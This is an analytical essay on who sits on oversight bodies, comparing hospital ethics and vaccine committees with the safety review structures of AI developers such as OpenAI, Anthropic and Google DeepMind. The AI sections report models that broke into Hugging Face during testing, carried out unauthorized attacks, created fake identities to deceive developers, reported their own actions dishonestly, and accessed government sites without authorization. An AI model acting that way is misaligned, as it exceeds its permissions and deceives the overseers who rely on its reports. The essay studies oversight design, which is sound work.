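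By the hearing, ACIP hadn't met since Murphy's order and had canceled two meetings. The order restored the earlier recommendations but left the committee unable to make new ones. In *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government pointed out that no newly licensed vaccine for flu, COVID or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) could be added to the schedule while ACIP was unable to act. For a new vaccine's makers and patients, the lack of a quorum has the same effect as a vote against the vaccine.

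## Clinical ethics committees and advice that need not be followed

ACIP's advice carries weight partly because insurers and government programs rely on it when they decide which vaccines to cover. Most clinical ethics committees have no similar backing, and doctors are usually free to reject their advice. Even if a study shows that a committee's members change its advice, separate evidence is needed to show that the advice changes what happens to the patient.

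### How a committee handles a dispute

Suppose doctors want to take an unconscious man off a ventilator and his daughter objects. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a random sample of 600 US general hospitals in 2017 and 2018, of which 462 responded. At every responding hospital with an active ethics service, anyone involved in a case, including the daughter, could ask for a consultation. Only 2.4 percent of services required permission from the attending physician, the doctor with primary responsibility for the patient.

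A small team generally handles consultations in 65 percent of hospitals, a single consultant in 19 percent, and the full committee in only 16 percent. In hospitals with at least 400 beds, consultants working alone handle nearly half of all cases, so choosing the consultant for one of those cases amounts to choosing the entire board.

The consultants read the patient's chart and talk to the people involved. More services often or always spoke one-on-one with clinical staff (91 percent) than with the patient or family (70 percent). At the University of California, Irvine, the ethics team usually met the doctors within 24 hours but met the patient only as needed, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*. Like IRB members who rely on a primary reviewer's summary, such a team may know a dispute mainly through one side's account.

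Consultants recommended a single best course of action in 46 percent of cases and described a range of acceptable options in 50 percent. In the rest they made no specific recommendation. If the team tells the daughter and the doctors that either choice would be acceptable, its advice does not resolve their dispute.

Consultants mostly seem to work toward agreement with others as well as among themselves. Orr and Shelton (2009), in *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, describe a consultant who works with the healthcare team to reach an acceptable outcome, and think a subcommittee of three or four could work in much the same way. Some services practice "ethics facilitation", in which consultants help the parties reach a consensus and don't have to recommend anything. Fox and colleagues didn't ask about voting in their 16 questions on ethics services, so it's unclear how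 often committees vote. Where the aim is to get the doctors and the daughter to agree, a decisive vote within the committee matters little, and a member has to influence the outcome by persuading people, including some who aren't on the committee.

### Who gives the advice

In the survey, 24 percent of the people who performed consultations were physicians and 23 percent were nurses. Social workers, chaplains and administrators each made up about a tenth. Only 4 percent were lay people, 3 percent lawyers and 2 percent ethicists. The median hospital had seven consultants. One lay person would be 14 percent of a group that size, so most hospitals probably have none. UC Irvine's team included someone from legal or risk management, a department with an interest in avoiding lawsuits against the hospital.

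Only 8 percent of these people had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. About 40 percent had learned the job under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and about as many had learned it without such supervision.

The mix of professions has changed since a similar survey in 2000, when physicians were 34 percent of the total and nurses 31 percent. Yet consultants recommended a single best course in 46 percent of cases in both surveys. This is weak evidence that their professions matter little, because neither figure shows which course they recommended. A team of doctors that always advised withdrawing treatment would produce the same percentage as a team of chaplains that always advised continuing it.

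### Whether the adviser changes the advice

The obvious test is to give the same case to different consultants, as researchers have done with IRBs. *Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes a study in which two American and two Japanese experts analyzed the case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. Both pairs tried to build consensus, but they differed in their recommendations and in how they assessed the treatments and the surrogate, the person who makes decisions for a patient who can't. The study had too few experts to distinguish a national difference from ordinary disagreement between consultants.

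Fox and colleagues found that 15 percent of services never recommended a single best course, while 8 percent always did. Some of this variation may reflect different ideas about a consultant's role. But the median service handled only three cases a year, and a service with just one case could only be counted as "never" or "always".

Neither study compared professions. There seems to be no good evidence on whether a nurse, a chaplain and a lawyer would give the daughter different advice, or whether adding a lay person to the team would change the advice. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, who studied a German hospital's consultations in *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (2021), complain of "an astonishing lack of evidence in the whole field".

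This gap should be easier to fill than the one for IRBs. A typical US case involves four people from a pool of seven, so different people handle different cases at the same hospital. If a hospital assigned consultants by rota, each would get a similar mix of cases on average, much as the lay judges in Gothenburg do. In addition, 87 percent of services already keep internal notes on every case.

Suppose one consultant advises continuing treatment in 40 percent of disputes about it, and a colleague does so in 60 percent. A researcher would need about 97 such disputes per consultant to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hospitals with 500 or more beds average about 75 consultations of all kinds a year, so one hospital might need several years to collect enough cases, but a group of hospitals could do it much faster.

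### From advice to action

Even a large effect on advice can have a small effect on what people do. Suppose the example board only advises, and an executive makes the final decision. The executive blocks a dangerous release 60 percent of the time if the board advises it, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Replacing one insider with an outsider raises the chance that the board advises blocking from 3.3 to 6.6 percent. The chance that the executive blocks the release then rises by:

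0.033 × (0.60 − 0.10) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

This assumes that the advice changes the decision. An executive may side with the board only because both have seen the same alarming test results.

How often doctors follow a committee's recommendations is a poor measure of whether the committee changes their decisions. If it always recommended what doctors had already planned, they would follow its advice every time and it would have changed nothing. Few hospitals could reliably supply the figure, because only 19 percent had a formal process for evaluating their ethics service with data on its consultations.

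Who sits on a committee may also affect whether families accept its advice, even when the advice is the same. The daughter might accept a recommendation to stop treatment from a committee that included a disability advocate, but reject it from four of the hospital's doctors. Robert Truog, a Harvard physician and ethicist, writes in *Medical Futility* (2009) that these disputes most often involve families from disadvantaged groups, who may have had trouble getting good care before and have reason to distrust a hospital that now wants to stop treatment. If he's right, including outsiders could make those families more willing to accept the advice, even if the outsiders agreed with the doctors about everything, though nobody seems to have tested this.

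### When the committee's finding can end treatment

Texas is a special case. Under its Advance Directives Act of 1999, a doctor who thinks life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate can take a dispute with the patient's family to a hospital committee. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must help look for someone else willing to continue the treatment. Once a deadline passes, the hospital may stop treatment against the family's wishes, and the law protects it and its staff from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. A court can extend the deadline if a transfer seems likely. But Pope (2016), in *Texas Advance Directives Act*, says the dominant view is that courts can't review the substance of the committee's decision.

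Truog describes the case of Sun Hudson, who was born in Houston in 2004 with a rare, fatal form of dwarfism that left his chest too narrow for him to breathe properly. His mother wanted intensive care to continue, but his doctors at Texas Children's Hospital considered it futile, and the hospital's bioethics committee agreed. In March 2005 a judge found that no other provider would take him. The next day the hospital withdrew treatment, and Sun died.

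Committees usually side with the doctors. In a survey covering the law's first five years, hospitals reported 256 cases, and the committees agreed with the doctor in about 70 percent of them. At Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital, they did so in 30 of 34 cases between 2000 and 2013. Committees didn't necessarily side with the family in the remaining cases, because some patients die, and some families change their minds, before a committee decides.

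These figures can't show whether the committees are biased, because doctors settle most disputes before referral and choose which of the rest to refer. Pope cites data from 16 large hospitals that had 974 disputes over futile treatment but used the legal process in only 65. A committee that sees only the doctors' strongest cases is likely to agree with them often, whoever its members are.

The committee's agreement doesn't determine what happens either. In the five-year survey, 78 patients were still alive when the waiting period, then ten days, ended. Hospitals stopped treatment for 33 of them and continued it for 45, even though the law allowed them to stop. These counts are rough, since the outcomes in Pope's account add up to 265 rather than 256.

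The law may also affect disputes that no committee formally decides. Pope suggests that families who know a hospital has this power may reluctantly give in. At Baylor University Medical Center, relatives agreed to stop treatment in 12 of 14 disputes in the year before the law and in 32 of 36 in the first 16 months after it, almost the same share. But disputes rose from 14 a year to the equivalent of 27 a year. Perhaps doctors raised the subject more readily once they had legal protection, or the hospital counted more carefully.

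### Hospital insiders

Critics object most strongly to the membership of these committees. According to Pope, 56 percent of the hospitals in one Texas survey had a special committee for such disputes, separate from their ethics committee. Half of those committees had five or fewer members. Most consisted entirely of doctors and administrators, and hardly any included a community representative. Truog warned in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, quoted in First Things' *NEJM Commentary Against Futile Care Theory* (2007), that the process could become "a rubber-stamp mechanism" for overriding families.

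The objection is stronger because intensive care is expensive, and a hospital may lose money by continuing it. Pope describes the case of Kalilah Roberson-Reese, who suffered brain damage at Memorial Hermann after her breathing tube fell out. The hospital began the dispute process within days. She had used up her Medicaid benefits, and a lawsuit by the campaign group Texas Right to Life alleged that the hospital was trying to hide its mistakes. These are allegations, but committee members who work for a hospital are badly placed to dispel them.

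The proposed remedies would fix different problems. Some reformers want at least a quarter of the members to come from outside the hospital. A doctor from across town could fill such a seat and have no stake in the hospital's finances, but she might think about dying patients much as its own doctors do. Others want members from disability and aging organizations, who would be more likely to bring different values. Hardly any of the special committees in the Texas survey had community representatives. There were too few to compare with the rest, which makes the critics' complaint about uniform membership hard to test.

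Defenders reply that the committees restrain doctors. Stuart Pickell, a Fort Worth physician quoted by the Texas Medical Association, said of the time before ethics committees, "The doctor would just decide." Pope says instead that doctors without legal protection generally give in to families because they fear being sued, which would mean that the law took power away from families. Even if Pickell is right, his argument shows at most that a committee of insiders is better than no committee, not that outsiders would decide the same way.

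In a 2014 talk, *Medical futility in Texas*, Tom Mayo, one of the law's main authors, argued that most criticisms of it rest on misconceptions. Mayo had served on five hospital ethics committees. But another supporter of the law conceded, "I can't promise you there's not some rogue hospital or committee out there."

The search for another hospital is supposed to act as a second opinion, but the other hospitals may not judge the case independently. Pope says that few will take a patient once a committee has called the treatment inappropriate, so their refusals may partly repeat the first committee's opinion. That would make them weaker evidence that the committee was right.

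### The 2023 changes

Texas amended the law in 2023. The current version, in the Texas *Health and Safety Code*, gives families more time and committees more guidance.

| | Before September 2023 | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | Seven days |
| Time to find another provider | 10 days | 25 days |
| Who may come with the decision-maker | Not specified | Close relatives and up to four others, such as a lawyer or doctor |
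| What the committee must consider | Not specified | Five factors, including pain and the patient's documented wishes |
| Who may not sit on the committee | The attending physician | The attending physician |

Committees can no longer judge a patient's quality of life. They also can't consider a pre-existing disability unless it bears on whether the treatment is medically appropriate. If clearer criteria leave less room for members' values, these rules might make it matter less who sits on a committee. But a committee still has to decide whether a treatment's benefit outweighs the pain it causes, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that.

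The dispute process still doesn't require an outside member. At the meeting, the family's decision-maker is entitled to a written list of each member's first name, last initial and title, so families can see how many members are doctors.

Hospitals must now report on these cases to the state. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) says the agency received no reports for the last four months of 2023, which isn't surprising because hospitals have 180 days to file. The required reports cover the patient's age, race, sex and insurance, and whether the hospital withdrew treatment. They don't have to include what the committee decided or who its members were, so even complete reporting won't show whether membership affects the decision.

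## Who sits on the safety bodies of frontier AI developers

Outsiders usually can't find out who reviewed a new AI model, whereas a family in a Texas treatment dispute can get a list of the names and titles of the people on the hospital's committee. The largest developers' safety frameworks tend to specify who makes the final decision, but not who else takes part in the review or how they settle disagreements. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, these policies commonly promise both internal and external oversight. What counts as oversight varies a lot between developers.

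### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews models that could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The group dates back to the framework's first version, from December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

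The group works mainly from two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The group uses this report to decide whether the model has reached a "High" threshold, meaning it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, or a "Critical" one, meaning it opens up a new kind of route. If the model has reached either, the group reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections are good enough.

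The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend better safeguards or a different kind of release. These options resemble an IRB's approval, deferral and approval with conditions. The framework doesn't list refusal, although a condition that nobody knows how to meet would have the same effect. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

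OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The framework says the group provides a diversity of perspectives, but doesn't name the members or reserve a seat for an outsider or any profession. The chair makes any final decision the group needs.

Leadership then decides whether to release the model. It can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. A unanimous recommendation against a release therefore has no more formal force than one the chair makes over everyone else's objections. A new member has to persuade the executive who decides, and that executive, or the chief executive who delegated the decision, also controls whether the member keeps the seat next year.

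The group's members may be more willing to object than members of a board with a veto, because executives who can overrule a group have less reason to fill it with people who agree with them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without a list of members or a record of their advice.

The group may ask independent experts for their opinions. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned a separate Frontier Risk Council of outside cyber defenders. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision, but the framework includes no promise to reveal whether anyone in the group disagreed.

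These rules may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI thought its Preparedness Framework no longer fit the systems it was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on rules for the safety documents it wants before training continues, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. But the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be version 2, from April 2025.

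### The committee above the executives

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors and oversees the executives' decisions. When the board created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced at the same time that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Because these changes coincided, comparing the committee's decisions before and after that month wouldn't separate the effect of Altman's departure from the effects of the other changes.

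In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for about a year, and OpenAI made commitments to both. The committee stayed with the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's.

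The committee therefore has a veto, unlike the Safety Advisory Group. But the executives' decision to release stands unless the committee or the board acts. The committee is also less separate from the company than the structure suggests, because Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will now stay out of all model evaluations there and anything that involves OpenAI, so the government will lose some of his expertise.

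Christiano is an outsider because he no longer works at OpenAI, but he is hardly a lay member. His opinions about risk may be more distinctive than his training. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the problem. If they already agree with him, replacing one of them with him may change fewer decisions than his published views suggest.

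The effect of one appointment also depends on how often the committee examines releases. In the earlier example, an executive advised by seven insiders blocks 11.7 percent of dangerous releases. Suppose an oversight committee halts half of the remaining dangerous releases it examines, and a new expert member would raise that share to 60 percent.

| Share of allowed releases the committee examines | Dangerous releases blocked without the expert | Dangerous releases blocked with the expert |
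|---|---|---|
| All | 55.8% | 64.7% |
| One in ten | 16.1% | 17.0% |

The expert adds almost nine percentage points if the committee examines every release, and less than one if it examines one in ten. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. That should keep the committee from missing a big release, but a briefing from the people who want to launch falls far short of an independent examination.

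### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, nearly three weeks after Christiano announced he was joining, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Associated Press called this a delay (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026), while other outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the launch. The company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so in an IRB's terms the decision was closer to a deferral than a refusal.

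The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than the previous one in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorization and one on reporting what it had done.

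*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI had released that model, so there was a fairly clear case for holding back a new version that did worse on similar tests.

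OpenAI does not appear to have said which body made the decision. The Associated Press reported that researchers had voiced concerns, and Jain explained the result, but neither shows who decided. An executive probably did, because the Preparedness Framework gave the final decision to Altman or someone he designated.

The Safety Advisory Group should have been involved too. The framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) for any model with High or Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, and its successor was presumably at least as capable. It is not public whether the group recommended against the launch or whether the Safety and Security Committee discussed it.

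There is no public evidence that Christiano's arrival affected the decision. OpenAI had begun to hold models back before he joined. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and at first made the model available to only a limited set of organizations. Constantin reported that by August 18 OpenAI had also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold.

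The company was also under growing pressure in September. It had disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and the week before the announcement it had paused training of its most advanced models. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Any of this could have led the company's executives to make the same decision even if Christiano had never joined the board.

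Both events could also have had the same cause. A company that had become more worried about its models might appoint a director known for taking catastrophic risk seriously and, separately, hold back a model that failed its tests.

Christiano may still have had an effect. He might have argued against the launch in private, or executives might have expected him to object. The committee's minutes could help show whether he did, and so could the date OpenAI set the standard that the model missed. If OpenAI set it before he arrived and the model clearly fell short, the decision would probably have been the same with anyone in his seat.

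Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects that a private company made it alone. He argues that governments should assess models before release, because companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market and the next company may not be so careful. If he is right, who sits on a company's safety body matters less than whether anybody outside the company has a vote.

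### What the reviewers get to hear

The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee both depend on staff for evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness team used to produce much of that evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July.

OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the team still existed and had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain. In both accounts, senior people within existing teams now lead the work on each risk. The dispute is mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

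The change could strengthen or weaken safety review. People who work next to the engineers may notice problems sooner, and executives may find them harder to ignore than a separate team that files reports. But they may feel more pressure to let their colleagues' product go ahead. TNW also points out that no single team now sees all the risks. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra only weeks after the reported reorganization, so the new arrangement evidently didn't stop it from acting on bad test results.

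Reorganizing a safety body's staff can change its decisions even if every member stays. At ACIP, Kennedy replaced the committee and also changed who prepared its evidence, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. A comparison of OpenAI's decisions before and after Christiano's appointment likewise needs to account for the summer's reorganization.

Another dispute that autumn concerned what staff may say. A week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had all worked on safety or alignment, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They feared that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and they asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on such contacts.

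The three denied leaking to the press and said they had stayed within their jobs when dealing with outsiders. Wang had also accidentally opened a sensitive email, through access to an executive's inbox that she said the IT department had failed to remove. She reported it within minutes. OpenAI may describe these events differently, and an outsider can't tell from the letter alone whether the dismissals were fair.

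But even justified dismissals could leave the safety bodies less informed if other employees can't tell what is allowed. A director who would have halted a release over a researcher's worry can't do so if the researcher keeps quiet. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations in November, though the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

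### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 made two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for deciding whether a model could go ahead. They decided after staff prepared a report on the model's capabilities and safeguards, with comments from other experts. They then informed the board of directors of their decision, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Both decision-makers were co-founders with large holdings of Anthropic shares.

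Anthropic's trust has power over who sits on the company's board, not over individual releases. Anthropic says publicly that the trust can elect a majority of the directors and that the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trustees are better protected from financial pressure than a safety officer who owns a lot of company stock, but they are also less directly involved in release decisions. A trustee who disliked a release would have to go through the directors, who would then have to go through the chief executive. By the time a new director took office, the model might have been on sale for months. The trust probably has more influence over what kind of person runs the company than over what happens to a particular model.

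The early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave one or more internal councils the job of approving plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. These included the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and a vice president. These councils may be the closest of all to an IRB, because a group was responsible for approval. However, the framework didn't list the councils' members or explain what happens if they disagree.

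Under Microsoft's framework from the same year, staff wrote an assessment and a recommendation for the executives in charge of AI governance, who could delegate the final decision. Under Meta's, researchers assessed the risk, with outside experts where appropriate, and senior managers made the decision. The table compares the five companies. The entries for the last four come from their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since.

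| Developer | Who reviews the model | Who makes the final decision | Which names are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | The chief executive or a delegate, though a Foundation committee can halt a release | Directors on the committee, but not the advisory group |
| Anthropic | Staff, with comments from other experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Both decision-makers |
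| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | The councils | The councils' leaders |
| Microsoft | Staff, who write a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not public |
| Meta | Researchers, with outside experts where appropriate | Senior managers | Not public |

None of the five frameworks specifies how many votes approval takes or reserves a seat on the internal body for an outsider. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, one or a few executives decide, so the usual question of whether one more board member would tip the vote hardly applies. Replacing the deciding executive would usually matter more than replacing anyone else.

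### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with how AI developers govern themselves, and none of them says who has to sit on a safety body.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance that ensures the company follows the framework. The law doesn't specify who carries out the review or whether they can stop a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework, and it doesn't reserve seats on a review body for anyone.

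Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done properly. The code suggests a board committee for the oversight and an internal auditor for the checking. Under the code, the people responsible need enough authority and resources, but they don't have to include a lay member, an outsider or someone from any particular profession.

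OpenAI has already added another body because of these duties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives oversight of serious risks, for European purposes, to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. The framework doesn't name them or explain what would happen if they disagreed with the executives in San Francisco. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides. The Irish directors and the Safety and Security Committee both oversee important changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

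A California hospital's IRB can't vote on a survey that requires full-board review unless a nonscientist is present, but an AI developer in the same state can have a model that will reach millions of people reviewed entirely by its own engineers. The nearest thing to a membership rule for developers is an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, which applies only to OpenAI and limits the chair of its Safety and Security Committee to an observer role on the company's board.

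### Two boards that fell apart

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned that year. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met.

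Google had presumably wanted a range of political views, and some of its staff considered one of those views disqualifying. The choice of members clearly affected whether the council would exist, but the council was purely advisory and never discussed a case, so nobody knows whether James or anyone else on it would have changed a decision.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had more success. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones that carried Tasers, for police use only. Soon afterward a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the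 one the board had opposed.

The board had voted eight to four, so replacing any one member would not have changed its advice, and Smith went ahead despite that advice. Nine members, most of the board, then resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. The members may have had more influence by leaving together than by voting, though Smith was also facing heavy criticism from outside the board.

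## Whether the evidence carries over to AI labs, and what it implies for design

At Axon, replacing one member of the ethics board would have changed neither its advice nor the chief executive's decision. For the choice of members to change what an AI developer releases, four things have to be true:

1. The people who might sit on the safety body differ in how much risk they accept.
2. Those differences survive discussion.
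3. Some cases are close enough for one seat to matter.
4. The verdict binds the people who release the model.

If all four hold, changing the members changes some releases.

### Whether members differ, and whether it lasts

The best evidence for the first premise is that the FDA's consumer representatives were about 13 percentage points less likely to vote yes than comparable members when everyone voted simultaneously.

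AI companies, however, recruit from a smaller pool of people. They want reviewers who understand their models, can pass a security check and won't leak, and the people who qualify may think alike. But Christiano qualified even though he had publicly warned about catastrophic risk, so a company with seven like-minded reviewers could have chosen differently. Different reviewers wouldn't necessarily be more cautious, since members of the public were more willing than IRB members to accept early cancer trials in children.

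Discussion might remove these differences, especially if members dislike dissenting. Some lay judges in Gothenburg seem to have disliked it, and a newcomer to a safety body would feel the same pressure from colleagues who know the model far better than she does. But the Gothenburg judges' politics affected verdicts even though they discussed cases before voting.

The second premise is also stricter than it needs to be. A difference can disappear because the newcomer persuaded the others, as women seem to have done in sex discrimination cases on American appeals panels. The premise only needs to require that the board reach a decision it wouldn't have reached without her, and that decision can be unanimous.

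### Close cases and binding verdicts

When 12 English committees reviewed the same trial of blood transfusions for premature babies, nine approved it and three refused, so a case can be close even when every reviewer has the same file. AI companies have tried to reduce the judgment their reviews require by specifying in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards. If a test result settles whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, who reviews that result hardly matters.

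The thresholds aren't that precise, though. OpenAI describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reviewers still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected. They then have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is much like judging whether a medical trial's risks are reasonable. But OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, and only after more tests concluded that it did. The new evidence seems to have settled that case, and might have done so for any group of reviewers.

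The fourth premise is the weakest, because executives make the final decision at most of the large developers. Under the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's two decision-makers had to inform the directors before going ahead, so the directors could object but had no vote. One reply is that advice can still influence executives, who will look reckless if they ignore a written warning and the model then does harm. Another is that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so the premise holds there for any release the committee examines.

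The example board shows how much depends on the second and fourth premises. Suppose discussion halves the gap between the outsider and the insiders, so that she votes to block a dangerous release with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. Suppose also that the board only advises the executive from the earlier example, who blocks such a release 60 percent of the time on its advice and 10 percent otherwise. Replacing an insider with her then raises the chance of blocking the release by:

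(0.4 − 0.2) × 0.082 × (0.6 − 0.1) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

If the same appointee instead persuades her colleagues, as in the earlier example, and the board's verdict is binding, she raises the chance by 15 points, from 3.3 to 18.2 percent.

### How AI companies differ from hospitals

A safety body might review only a handful of major releases a year, far fewer cases than a busy IRB sees. Its members can therefore spend days on one release, and those who don't lead the review have a better chance to contribute than most IRB members do. The body also has fewer precedents to follow, which should give its current members more influence.

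Small effects are also valuable because the stakes of each decision are high. Suppose one release in 20 is dangerous, and a dangerous release does $100 billion of damage. A member who raises the chance of blocking a dangerous release by one percentage point prevents an average of $50 million of damage per release (0.05 × 0.01 × $100 billion). No study of one company's releases could detect an effect that small, but it would easily justify her fee, unless she also held up many safe releases.

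IRBs and AI safety boards both depend on documents from the people they review. An IRB member who doubts a protocol can look up earlier research on the drug, but a safety board member has no published research to check on an unreleased model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders learn how companies use their models internally only when the companies choose to disclose it. An expert on a safety board may therefore be of little use unless she can see the raw test results and ask for new tests.

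Secrecy also limits what outsiders can say if they resign in protest, which is their last resort. The members who left Axon's board could explain why publicly. But outside assessors who test OpenAI's models before release sign nondisclosure agreements, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and a member of a safety body would probably have to sign one too.

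Hospitals want income from research, and Coast depended on its fees, but an AI developer may stand to gain or lose billions of dollars on one launch while a rival prepares its own. That much money probably gives employees who own shares the same incentive, whatever their professions. The gap between insiders and outsiders could therefore be wider than on an IRB. Executives would also have a stronger motive to choose outsiders who won't object.

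Finally, an AI lab may have more trouble finding qualified outside reviewers than a big hospital, which can usually find another cardiologist. OpenAI said in 2025 that some of its tests took equipment and expertise that are uncommon outside the major labs. In those tests, it retrained a model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, think it would be impractical to exclude every evaluator with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the right skills. They would rather have evaluators disclose and manage their ties. That depends on evaluators being honest, and some IRB members never disclose their conflicts.

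### Proposals for boards at AI companies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces if it wants a board to reduce the risks its AI poses to society.

| Question | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What does the board do? | Advise leaders, oversee development and release, interpret the company's principles, guard against extreme risks, or choose company directors |
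| What is its legal form? | A separate organization or a group of employees |
| Who sits on it? | People with different expertise and seniority, for different terms, hours and pay |
| How does it decide? | By various majorities and quorums, with verdicts that bind the company or only advise it |
| What resources does it have? | Money from the company or from donors, and information from managers, from its own inquiries or from hired experts |

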